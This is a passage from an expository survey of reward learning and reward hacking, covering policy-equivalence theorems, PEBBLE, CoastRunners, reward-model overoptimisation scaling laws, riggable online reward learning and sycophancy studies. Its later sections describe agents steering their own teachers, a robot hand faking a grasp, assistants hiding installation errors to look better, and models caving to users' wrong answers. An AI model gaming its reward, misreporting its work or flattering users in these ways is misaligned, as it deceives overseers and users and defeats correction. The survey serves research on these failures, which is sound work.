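The rock example has one reward and many best policies. Many rewards can also share one set of best policies, and Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly when. Take an original reward R₁ and a new one R₂. They have the same best policies if and only if there is a function Ψ, which gives each state a number, such that for every state s and action a

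$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s, a, S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\right] \le \Psi(s)$$

with equality exactly when a was one of the best actions in s under R₁. Here S′ is the state the action leads to, which may depend on chance, and the 𝔼 stands for the average over the possibilities.

Under the new reward, Ψ(s) is V\*(s), the best possible return from s, and the left-hand side is the best possible return from s after taking action a first. So the condition requires all actions that were best under the old reward to still achieve V\*(s), and all other actions to achieve less, no matter how much less.

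Several familiar changes pass this test:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
- adding the potential-based shaping of Ng, Harada and Russell
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same
- lowering the reward for an action that was already worse than the best one, by any amount.

Because of the last of these, a perfectly steered robot behaves the same whether the penalty for hitting the rock is 1 point or a million. Watching it reach the goal a thousand times would not reveal the size of the penalty.

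Human feedback that breaks a tie fails the test, because the theorem requires tied actions to stay tied. A small bonus for the wide route is meant to break the tie, by making the near route slightly worse than the best and so removing it from the optimal set. This doesn't lower the task score as long as the remaining policies were all optimal under the old reward. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, a small enough weight on the human reward guarantees this. Such an environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a gap between the highest return and the next highest, and a small enough bonus cannot close it.

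Fewer changes to the reward leave behaviour unchanged if the agent doesn't always take the best action. Skalse and colleagues also consider agents that choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones, including the type that soft actor-critic aims for. For these agents, only shaping and moving reward between outcomes have no effect on behaviour. Doubling every reward makes such a robot choose better actions more consistently, and raising the penalty for a crash makes it crash less.

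The theorem is about exactly optimal policies, which few training runs find. Skalse and colleagues point out that a designer may want the new reward to rank all policies in the same order as the old one, including the poor ones, since a real algorithm may stop at any of them. Two rewards with identical best policies can easily produce different agents if one is harder to learn from.

### A walker on one leg

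The best-known case among simulated robots is *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), which makes two additions to the comparison loop of Christiano and colleagues. Before anyone gives feedback, the agent explores on its own, seeking situations unlike those it has already met, so people have varied behaviour to compare from the start. Whenever the reward model changes, the software recalculates the reward for all the agent's past experience so the agent can reuse it.

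With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three tasks, including getting a two-legged robot called Walker to walk. The scores were averages of ten runs.

Lee and colleagues then looked at how the robot moved. An agent trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on only one leg. After 200 comparisons by a person, another agent walked more naturally, on both legs. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, watching one-second clips and spending at most an hour on any experiment.

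The one-legged agent reached the maximum score, which proves that the hand-written reward does not require a second leg. At least one of the reward's best policies is therefore a gait that the designers presumably never pictured. The evidence for the other agent is a strip of video frames, which shows that it used both legs but not whether it also reached the maximum. If it did, the labels selected a better gait from among those with the same score, but if it scored slightly less, they improved the gait while lowering the score.

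The different gait could also come from the method's exploratory start, whatever the labels. Training a third walker by the same method on synthetic labels would test this, because those labels would not reflect anyone's opinion about legs. Some of the paper's other experiments suggest that the labels do matter. With 200 comparisons, the researchers taught a four-legged robot to wave a front leg, and they could choose which leg it waved or which way it spun, even though no single starting policy favours both directions. A one-legged robot learned a backflip from 50 comparisons, whereas Christiano and colleagues had needed 900.

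Lee and colleagues describe the one-legged walk as exploiting the reward. That description fits if the designer cared how the robot walked; otherwise, the walk is a choice the reward left open.

### When the score changes too

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak and colleagues ran an experiment much like the rock example, in which a simulated off-road vehicle had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. One policy was trained on the environment reward alone, and the other on the environment reward plus a human reward (λ = 0.2). The human reward was learned from 350 comparisons in which a person chose between trips with the same start, goal and obstacles. The person also ticked reasons for each choice, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path".

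| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Path length |
|---|---|---|
| Environment reward only | 67.5% ± 4.2 | 11.02 ± 0.96 |
| Environment reward and human reward | 77.5% ± 5.7 | 10.92 ± 0.19 |

The two policies' average paths differ in length by less than 1%. In an example where both reached the goal, the policy trained only on the environment reward passed much closer to an obstacle than the one also trained with human feedback. Adding human feedback also raised the success rate, which the task reward is based on, so it changed the score as well as the behaviour. This is probably because a vehicle that keeps its distance from obstacles crashes less often.

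Nayak and colleagues report only 30 test runs per policy across four random scenes. A ten-percentage-point difference is therefore just three extra successes, which could easily be due to chance.

A further comparison makes the source of the improvement less certain. The team trained four versions of the reward model on the same labels, again with λ = 0.2. With preferences alone, the policy succeeded 65.0% of the time, slightly less often than the policy with no human reward. Adding the reasons raised this to 68.3%, adding a smoothing term instead raised it to 81.7%, and adding both raised it to 73.3%. In blind comparisons, three annotators chose the paths of the preferences-only policy 23.1% of the time and those of the policy with smoothing 81.8% of the time.

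The smoothing term penalises large rewards and sudden jumps in reward between consecutive steps. It helps because labels on whole trips don't determine how to divide the reward among the steps, and some divisions guide a vehicle poorly while it is driving. All four versions used the same labels, so much of the benefit came from choosing among the rewards that fitted them.

Kazantzidis and colleagues also ask for reasons, but build them into the label. In one weighting they describe, an ordinary preference counts as 0.75, and a preference given because the other option was unsafe counts as 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 0.75 corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1, while a label of 1 keeps pushing the gap wider. In their experiments with real users, reasons could make the racing car safer or make it prioritise the danger the user had named. This sometimes led to worse performance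 or made the car less safe in another respect.

### Styles of play

Game studios may want an agent that plays like a cautious beginner or a speedrunner instead of one that only wins. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) retrains an agent that already plays well to match a style, using ten recorded episodes. A reward model learns to rate clips of the recorded play above clips of the agent's play. Training then shifts gradually from the environment reward to this learned reward.

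For simulated robots, the recordings came from other agents standing in for people. The usual reward adds together terms for staying upright, moving forward and saving effort. Liu and colleagues weighted these terms differently for each stand-in, so one stand-in's reward multiplied forward movement by ten and another's left it out. The table gives returns under the usual reward, and its last two columns are calculated from the differences Liu and colleagues report.

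| Robot and style | Original agent | Stand-in | Gradual retraining | Abrupt switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, forward movement × 10 | 103.1 | 105.3 | 104.4 | −0.1 |
| Walker2d, forward movement × 10 | 112.2 | 116.5 | 115.1 | 42.0 |
| HalfCheetah, forward movement ignored | 103.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | −0.3 |
| Walker2d, forward movement ignored | 112.2 | 20.7 | 22.9 | 23.4 |

In the first two rows, the retrained agents scored about the same as the originals. These rows are the study's closest examples of a different style at an equal score. Liu and colleagues also graded every agent on the stand-in's own reward. Of the nine approaches they ranked this way, gradual retraining came closest to the stand-in and the original agent came last. In the last two rows, matching the style meant losing most of the score, because an agent that copies someone with no interest in moving forward makes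 little progress.

The last column shows the result of replacing the environment reward with the learned one all at once. HalfCheetah lost its whole score, even for a style that scores 105. The agent forgot how to run before it had learned the new style, so the loss had nothing to do with the stand-in's preferences. A drop in task score after training on human feedback is therefore weak evidence that people wanted something other than the score.

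The team also tried *Space Invaders*, using groups of similar episodes from a public collection of recorded play. In one group, players tended to attack the second and fourth columns of invaders, and in another they tended to attack those on the left. An invader's points depend on its row, not its column, so a player who destroys them all earns the same points from them in any order. The retrained agents left patterns of surviving invaders much like those in the recordings. But games that end with different invaders left may also end with different scores, so these patterns alone do not show that the agents scored equally.

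### Conduct in text games

Text adventures allow many more kinds of behaviour that don't affect the score. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues had students read all 400,000 lines of source code from 25 commercial games of the 1980s. The students marked each morally good or bad action and graded it from 1 to 3. In one scene, the player comes across a victim and gets zero reward whether they help, do nothing, steal from the victim or destroy evidence.

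Moral and immoral actions don't always earn the same score. One game gives points for killing a lizard in a gruesome way. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral according to the students' labels.

The basic agent used a small language model to suggest actions and Q-learning, the method behind DQN, to choose among them by expected points. The team then added what they call an artificial conscience, a second language model trained to recognise wrongdoing in short descriptions of everyday situations. It changes the agent's estimate Q for an action a in context c to

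$$Q'(c, a) = Q(c, a) - \kappa \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[m(a) > \tau\right]$$

where m(a) is the model's score for how immoral the action is, and the last factor is 1 if that score exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. With κ set to 10, this in effect bans the action. For comparison, the team also used the students' own labels in place of the model, and tried taking 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action instead of banning it.

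| Agent | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Game reward only | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Penalty in the reward, from the model | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Ban, from the model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Penalty in the reward, from the students' labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Ban, from the students' labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The ban based on the model cut immorality by 39% and left progress almost unchanged. (The paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its tables.) The ban based on the students' labels removed nearly all the immorality and lowered completion by 0.16 percentage points. On average, then, the agents' harmful actions had contributed almost nothing to their progress.

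The effect of the model's ban varied by game. In *Moonmist*, it reduced immorality from 9.31 to 2.70 while completion rose slightly. In *Sherlock*, immorality fell from 2.25 to 1.56, but completion also fell, from 4.40% to 2.30%. In three games, the agent with the ban behaved worse than the one without it. A model that classifies actions by their wording alone will sometimes block harmless ones and miss harmful ones, and this one answered only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions correctly.

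The near-equal scores also come from agents that finished less than 4% of a game. Much of what such an agent does is aimless, so it can drop the harmful actions without losing points. The expert walkthroughs include few unnecessary immoral acts and still have an immorality score of 14.12. An agent good enough to finish these games would meet many more scenes in which earning points conflicts with the moral labels, and the ban would then reduce its progress.

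MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues published in 2023, also uses text games but labels conduct in more detail. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains that the benchmark records game points and achievements separately from power-seeking, disutility (harm to wellbeing) and thirteen types of ethical violation. The power measure is the total gain in four quantities, including money and influence, over a whole playthrough, averaged across several playthroughs. Because these records are separate, researchers can check which of two agents with equal points lied or stole more, or whether an agent gave up points to behave better.

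The 2025 paper steers agents as they choose actions, after they have finished training on the game. The steering changes what an agent does, and so its values in the sense used here, but it doesn't change the network that estimates the points, so removing the steering would restore the original behaviour.

### Would a fuller environment reward do the same?

In principle, a programmer could have fixed the behaviour in all these examples by writing a more complete reward, without human labels. If the designer of the rock example had subtracted 0.1 for every move beside the rock, the near route would score 9.6 and the robot would take the wide one. Which policies are best depends on the reward function, not on whether a programmer or a reward model supplied it.

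Some of the evidence supports the sceptic. The robot styles that Liu and colleagues wanted to match came entirely from new weights in a reward program. In the text games, subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each act labelled immoral reduced immorality by 60%, more than the model's ban did. But that penalty relied on six months of human judgement about particular scenes, and a fuller environment reward is a form of human feedback when people have labelled every action in advance.

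The off-road vehicle result does not clearly favour either human feedback or environment reward. The environment reward already penalised coming close to obstacles and jerky control, so Nayak and colleagues were not adding an obviously missing objective. Perhaps the obstacle penalty was too small, or training had not made full use of it. A fair test would retrain the first policy with a larger penalty and see whether it does as well as the one with human labels. Preferences without smoothing brought no improvement, so the result is not clear evidence for human labels either.

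A reward designer has to anticipate problems. Someone who saw the one-legged walk could add a penalty for an idle leg, but the robot might avoid the penalty by tapping the spare foot on the ground as it hopped, and the designer would have to try again. A person comparing clips can reject both gaits on sight without defining a good one. Correcting the one-legged walk this way took 200 comparisons.

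Human comparisons also leave ties. Two gaits that look the same on screen get the same labels, even if one uses far more torque, which a program can easily measure, and wears out the motors. Which gait the agent learns then depends on its starting weights, its exploration and the learning algorithm.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if two sources of information about a reward each resolve an ambiguity the other leaves, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. That is a reason to train on environment reward and human feedback together, as Nayak and colleagues did. Skalse and colleagues add that most ways of learning a reward leave similar ambiguities as long as the environment stays the same, and they suggest collecting data in several environments.

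## Errors in the reward and how agents exploit them

An agent can earn high reward through behaviour that the designer or the labellers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. Agents trained on environment reward and agents trained on human feedback both do this, but they exploit different faults. A hand-written reward usually leaves something out, and the omission is the same in every situation and at every stage of training. A reward model trained on human feedback is fairly reliable about behaviour that labellers have often judged and much less reliable about other behaviour, so its mistakes depend on what the agent has already done.

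### A boat race with no reward for racing

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a boat that circled through the same few targets in the game *CoastRunners*. The game gives points for hitting targets but none for progress round the course. OpenAI had included it in an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It scored 20% higher on average than human players.

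The game calculated every point correctly, so more training would only have made the circling more efficient. Anyone who graded the agent by its score would have thought it excellent. Somebody had to watch the agent to notice the problem, as with the hand-written reward that let the Walker robot hop on one leg. A designer who has seen the problem can add a reward for progress, and the change applies everywhere on the course.

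OpenAI suggested that very little human feedback might have prevented the circling, but reported no test of this. Whether it worked would depend heavily on the format of the feedback. In a clip of one or two seconds, a boat hitting a target may look better than one that is just sailing on, and the labeller can't see that it has hit the same target many times before. Synthetic labels computed from the score would reproduce the fault exactly.

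A reward can also be open to hacking when it looks nearly right. Suppose three policies have true values of 0, 1 and 10, and the designer's reward gives them 0, 5 and 10. The reward ranks all three correctly. But an agent can choose at random between the worst policy and the best. If it picks the best one 49% of the time, it averages 4.9 on both measures. Switching to the middle policy then raises the designer's reward to 5 but cuts the true value to 1.

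*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) proves that if agents can randomise freely, two rewards that rank policies differently always allow a trade of this kind, unless one is constant. The theorem applies to both written and learned rewards. It shows that such a loss is possible, but not that training will end in one. In the example, an agent that kept improving would move on to the best policy.

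### How an agent finds a reward model's mistakes

With a reward model, the agent's own progress leads it to the errors:

1. Labellers compare clips of the current policy, and the reward model becomes fairly accurate about the situations in those clips.
2. The policy improves and begins to reach situations that no labelled clip contains.
3. With no labels to guide it there, the reward model gives some situations too little reward and others too much.
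4. The learning algorithm makes actions that led to high predicted reward more likely. The agent returns to the overestimated situations and avoids the underestimated ones.
5. The agent now spends much of its time where the model is least reliable. The predicted reward goes up, and the true reward may go down.

This is an example of distribution shift, in which a model is used on data that differs from its training data. The cycle can occur even if the reward model's errors are not mostly overestimates, because the agent's search selects the overestimates.

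A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows why this can lower the true reward. Let X be an option's true reward and Z an independent error, both normally distributed around zero, so that the predicted reward is X + Z. Among options with a predicted reward of x̂, the average true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

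Suppose that true rewards have a variance of 1 everywhere, while the error in predicted reward has a variance of 0.25 in familiar situations and 4 in unfamiliar ones. An agent that maximises predicted reward will choose an unfamiliar option with a predicted reward of 3 over a familiar one with a predicted reward of 2, even though the unfamiliar option's true reward averages only 0.6 and the familiar one's averages 1.6.

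If the error had the same variance everywhere, choosing the higher prediction would still be right on average, though the gain would be smaller than predicted. The damage comes from errors that grow as the agent moves away from the labelled data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same drift in language models, which strong optimisation pushes towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

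### Pong agents that never scored

Christiano and colleagues trained agents with the usual number of synthetic labels, but took all the labelled clips from the start of training. In *Pong*, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. This led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves indefinitely.

The team says this happens because the agent visits different situations as training goes on, so a reward model fitted to early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained *Pong* player misses most balls, so the early clips probably showed the agent losing many points and winning hardly any. The model could learn from these clips that missing is bad but had little evidence that scoring is good, so it rewards an endless rally as much as winning.

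These synthetic labels were all correct, but the learned reward left out scoring, much as the *CoastRunners* score left out racing. Labels from later play would have supplied that information.

In their main experiments, where labelling continued throughout, Christiano and colleagues also trained the Atari reward models on labels of random play before the agent started learning. This reduced the risk that the agent would learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model and never recover. The labelling rate then fell during training, dropping by about half each time the total number of training steps doubled.

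### Frozen reward models

For each of nine games, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had learned alongside them, and they did much worse in *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*. In these three games, the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed.

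Each of these reward models had already helped to train a successful agent. They probably failed with a new agent because their labels covered only the situations that the first agent had visited. The labels had closed any loophole the first agent found, but the new agent explored differently and found others.

Ibarz and colleagues also point to errors in timing. The learned rewards matched the game score less closely over short stretches of play than over long ones, and in some games the agent could exploit rewards that came slightly too early or too late. For instance, if a reward came too early, an agent could collect it and never finish the step it was meant to reward.

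The labels in these runs were synthetic, so human judgement can't have caused the collapse. The size of each collapse is uncertain because the published curves show only one run per game.

### What continued labelling corrects

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. If labelling continues, labellers see an exploit more often as the agent uses it more. An exploit that appears in one clip in 1,000 will be in only about 0.2% of random pairs, but if the agent learns to spend half its time on it, half of all random pairs will compare it with something else. The labeller prefers the other clip, and the reward model learns to predict less reward for the exploit. As in *PEBBLE*, the software also recalculates the reward for the agent's stored experience.

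Correcting an exploit with new labels takes time. In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, the full schedule provided roughly 50 labels per 100,000 steps at the start and about 5 at the end, so far fewer labels were available to correct exploits that the agent discovered late. Human labellers worked in batches about every six hours, and the agent took around 1.2 million steps between batches. Even with continued labelling, the score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

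Continued labelling is also much better at correcting overestimates than underestimates. An agent goes where the predicted reward is too high, which produces clips for people to judge. It avoids places where the predicted reward is too low, so people see few clips of them and the error can persist. The early *Pong* labels left the predicted reward for scoring too low, and later labels can correct this only if the agent sometimes scores by chance.

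Choosing clips more carefully might help, but choosing them by disagreement between reward models has not done so reliably. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models at once and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. They wanted to collect labels for situations the models could not yet predict well, but on some tasks the method worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues also tried it and dropped it because it slowed training without improving the results. Models trained on similar labels may also make the same wrong prediction, and comparing their predictions would then not reveal the error.

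### Low average error and a bad policy

Researchers usually check a reward model on labelled clips held out from its training. Both Atari projects set aside about 37% of their labels for this. But these clips come from the same play as the training clips, so the check measures accuracy only in situations the agent has already visited.

This can be misleading. In a small example, an agent has three possible actions, one of which is a glitch that is worthless and very rare in the data.

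| Action | Share of the data | True reward | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good move | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| Ordinary move | 49.9% | 5 | 5 |
| Glitch | 0.1% | 0 | 11 |

The model's average error on data like these is 11 × 0.001, or 0.011 on a scale of 10. An agent that maximises the predicted reward chooses the glitch every time and gets 0, the worst possible result. If the glitch were one example in a million, the average error would be a thousand times smaller, but the agent would behave just as badly.

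A low average error does guarantee a good policy if the data include enough of every action. Let ε be the average error and p the smallest share of the data that any action has. If the agent chooses a worse action than the best one, the errors on those two actions must add up to at least the reward it loses. Each of them counts for at least p in the average, so

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

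In the table, p is 0.001, so the bound is 11, which is too large to rule anything out. If every action had at least a tenth of the data, the agent could lose at most 0.11 from the same average error. An Atari game has far too many situations for a few thousand labels to cover them all.

More data of the same kind may not help either. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues of rewards with a simple linear form. The standard way of fitting such a reward to comparisons converges on the true reward, yet a policy trained on the fitted reward can fail. A pessimistic version, which lowers rewards where they are uncertain, succeeds under a condition on what the data cover. In the table, it would lower the glitch's reward the most.

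Another remedy limits the policy instead of the reward. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) defines reward hacking in terms of a proxy that people judged on one range of behaviour and that fails outside it. Its method optimises the proxy while keeping the agent close to a reference policy. If the agent in the example could take the glitch at most ten times as often as in the data, it would do so 1% of the time and lose about 0.1.

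### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy can move from its starting point before a reward model stops being a useful guide. They used language models that followed written instructions, and replaced the human labellers with a large "gold" reward model. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against one of these and graded its answers with the gold model.

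They measured the distance from the starting policy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which grows as the policy's probabilities for its answers move away from the original ones. With d as the square root of the KL, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.4, and gives the gain over the starting policy in standard deviations of the gold score.

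| KL from the starting policy | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 256 | 16.0 | −1.74 |

At a KL of 64, for example, the gain is 8 × (1 − 0.4 × log 8) = 8 × 0.168, or about 1.35. The policy has already passed its peak, although its score from the small reward model would still be rising. At a KL of 256, the policy is worse than before training.

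The team also tried best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train a policy. The language model writes n answers, and the software keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With this method, the gold reward followed the formula d(α − βd). They chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a lower β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training and peaked at almost the same KL. Penalising distance from the starting policy had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not give a higher gold reward at any given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

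Later work supports the general shape of the curve but leaves its exact form less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well.

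Aouad and colleagues added the number of comparisons, for which the 2022 experiments had found no clear law. Using theory and new experiments with a gold model, they conclude that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the policy may use. Extra distance therefore stops helping once K exceeds roughly log M, and the safe distance grows very slowly with the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in their experiments, raises √(log M) by only about 40%. The fit was good, but for the smallest reward model a plain log M did about as well. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, and no people gave labels.

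The 2022 formula also predicts how much continued labelling helps. If researchers collect new labels and retrain the reward model k times over a total distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final gain rises by βd log k. With the invented values, a policy that would gain nothing at a KL of 148 would gain 3.4 with two equal rounds. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for very short rounds.

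*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated retraining on a benchmark for language models. Over-optimisation tended to decrease from one round to the next, though the improvements became smaller. Restarting from the original policy each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could develop. With other starting points, policies often failed to recover from early over-optimisation, so a policy can remain flawed even after new labels correct the reward model.

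### A teacher the agent can influence

A drawback of continuing to label while the agent acts is that its actions can affect what people teach it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, analyse agents that know how they will learn their reward and plan for the reward they will end up with.

In one example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. The reward is 10 for banking and 1 for medicine. It doesn't matter whom the child asks if the parents are sure to agree, but if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

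Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's experience serves only as evidence about a fact that its actions can't change:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here h is the full record of actions and observations, R is a possible reward function and μ is a possible environment, including what each parent would say. The record can change the agent's estimate of which environment it is in, but the environment alone determines the correct reward function.

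A weaker condition is that the process be unriggable, meaning that the agent's actions don't change the average of the reward functions it might end up with. For example, if each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, both careers are equally likely whichever parent the child asks. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the reverse holds on average if the set of possible environments is large enough.

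An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the goals, so that its goal is for the other side to win. "White wins" and "black wins" remain equally likely to be its goal, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

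The team also trained agents on a small grid version of the career example. Money lies one step north of the start and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. An agent that asks nobody gives each career equal weight. For comparison, a second agent had to pursue whichever career the mother would name if asked, and the table shows both agents' scores based on her answer.

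| What the parents would say | First agent's plan | First agent's true reward | Second agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody, take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each answer equally likely | Ask the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either equally likely | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

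In the first row, the agent knows what the mother will say but walks over to ask her anyway, because banking becomes its goal only if it asks. Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a guaranteed loss of reward like this, while any riggable process leads to such a loss under some relabelling of its rewards. In the second row, the agent knows that both parents would say "doctor" and avoids hearing it.

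The Atari agents did not plan like this, because their algorithms maximised the reward that the current model predicted without forecasting how their play would affect later labels. But an agent can influence its teacher without planning to. Gao and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. Labellers who are fooled by such behaviour will keep rewarding it, however long they label. Language models can mislead their evaluators in similar ways.

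Agents could also exploit the rising standards that MacGlashan and colleagues found in their virtual-dog experiment. An agent that wanted high ratings and knew about these standards would have a reason to start badly. A fixed scoring program doesn't create this incentive, although some agents can tamper with the program.

The second agent in the table illustrates the remedy Armstrong and colleagues propose. The designer fixes a default policy, here walking to the mother, and defines the right reward as whatever the agent would have learned by following it. The agent's actual behaviour then can't change the target. But the designer has to correctly specify in advance both the default and what counts as asking a parent. The team thinks any process that lets people change the reward while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Such processes include the continued labelling that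 closed the loopholes in the Atari games. They suggest seeking a compromise that is almost unriggable but still easy to correct.

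## Language models trained on approval and on checkable results

A program can score some of a language model's tasks almost as a game does. It can compare the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run the model's code against a set of tests, and give a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call training on these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The alternative is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which works much as it did in the Atari games, except that people compare two replies instead of two clips.

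Comparing models trained on approval with models trained on checkable results requires a stricter measure than either training reward, such as a much larger set of tests or judgements by experts with no time limit. This measure replaces the task score.

Most of the Atari agents began with more or less random play, but a language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning starts. Developers usually also train it to imitate example answers before they use either reward. A habit seen after reinforcement learning may therefore have been present before it.

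Wang and colleagues describe both rewards as compressed versions of what people want. A reward model reduces many criteria to one number, which can come to depend mostly on easily produced features that often accompany good answers, such as length or an authoritative tone. A checker usually tests only the final result, so a sound derivation and a lucky guess with made-up reasoning earn the same reward.

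### Judging work that happens out of sight

A person who compares two Atari clips sees everything on the screen. A person who rates an assistant that browses the web or runs commands may see only its final message or a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when people give feedback on this basis. If s is what really happened and O(s) is what the person saw, the person judges the work by

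$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here G is the true return, and B is the probability that the person gives to each sequence of events s′ that could have produced what they saw. These beliefs are about what the agent has already done, whereas Dandekar and colleagues' labellers had beliefs about what an agent was able to do. The usual method assumes that people see everything, so it learns G_obs as if it were G, and the agent learns to do whatever looks best.

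Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, each relative to the truly best policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the agent makes people overestimate its work more, on average, and its work looks better as a result.
- Overjustification: the agent makes people underestimate its work less, but earns less true reward because of what it spends on making a good impression.

Neither definition requires any intention to deceive.

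Their example is an assistant that installs software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 10, a failure with a visible error message −4, and a failure with the message hidden −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping the installation is worth 0. Successes always appear in the log. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the user thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant skipped it, which gives an expected value of −1.2.

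| What the assistant does | True average | How it looks to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.4 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.2 |

The assistant learns to hide errors because hiding them looks best to the user, a behaviour called deceptive inflation. If the user thought a hidden failure was more than two-thirds likely, the assistant would learn to show errors instead.

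Overjustification requires a different kind of log, where a success leaves no message by default. If the user thinks an empty log has only a 20% chance of meaning success, they value a quiet installation at −1 on average, although its true value is 3. The assistant can instead print a long report of each success, with a penalty of 1 for the reader. The true value and the user's estimate are then both 2.5, so the assistant prints the reports even though the user would be better off without them. A more trusting user does no better, because if they think an empty log has more than a 25% chance of meaning success, the assistant gets the most credit for doing nothing.

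Lang and colleagues prove that the policy that looks best to people shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both whenever three conditions hold: what people see depends only on what happened, that policy is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not among those that look best.

A training method could correct for what people had seen and believed if it had that information. In four small tests with a simulated labeller, the usual method never found the best action, and a corrected method found it in three. In the fourth, the labeller's choices did not contain enough information to identify it. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error, so no comparison can show how much people dislike errors being hidden.

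### Agreement with the user

A user who asks for an opinion often can't check the answer, but can easily tell whether it agrees with their own. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, most often by agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. All five praised a text more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user doubted a correct answer, the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy could fall by as much as 27%, as it did for Llama 2.

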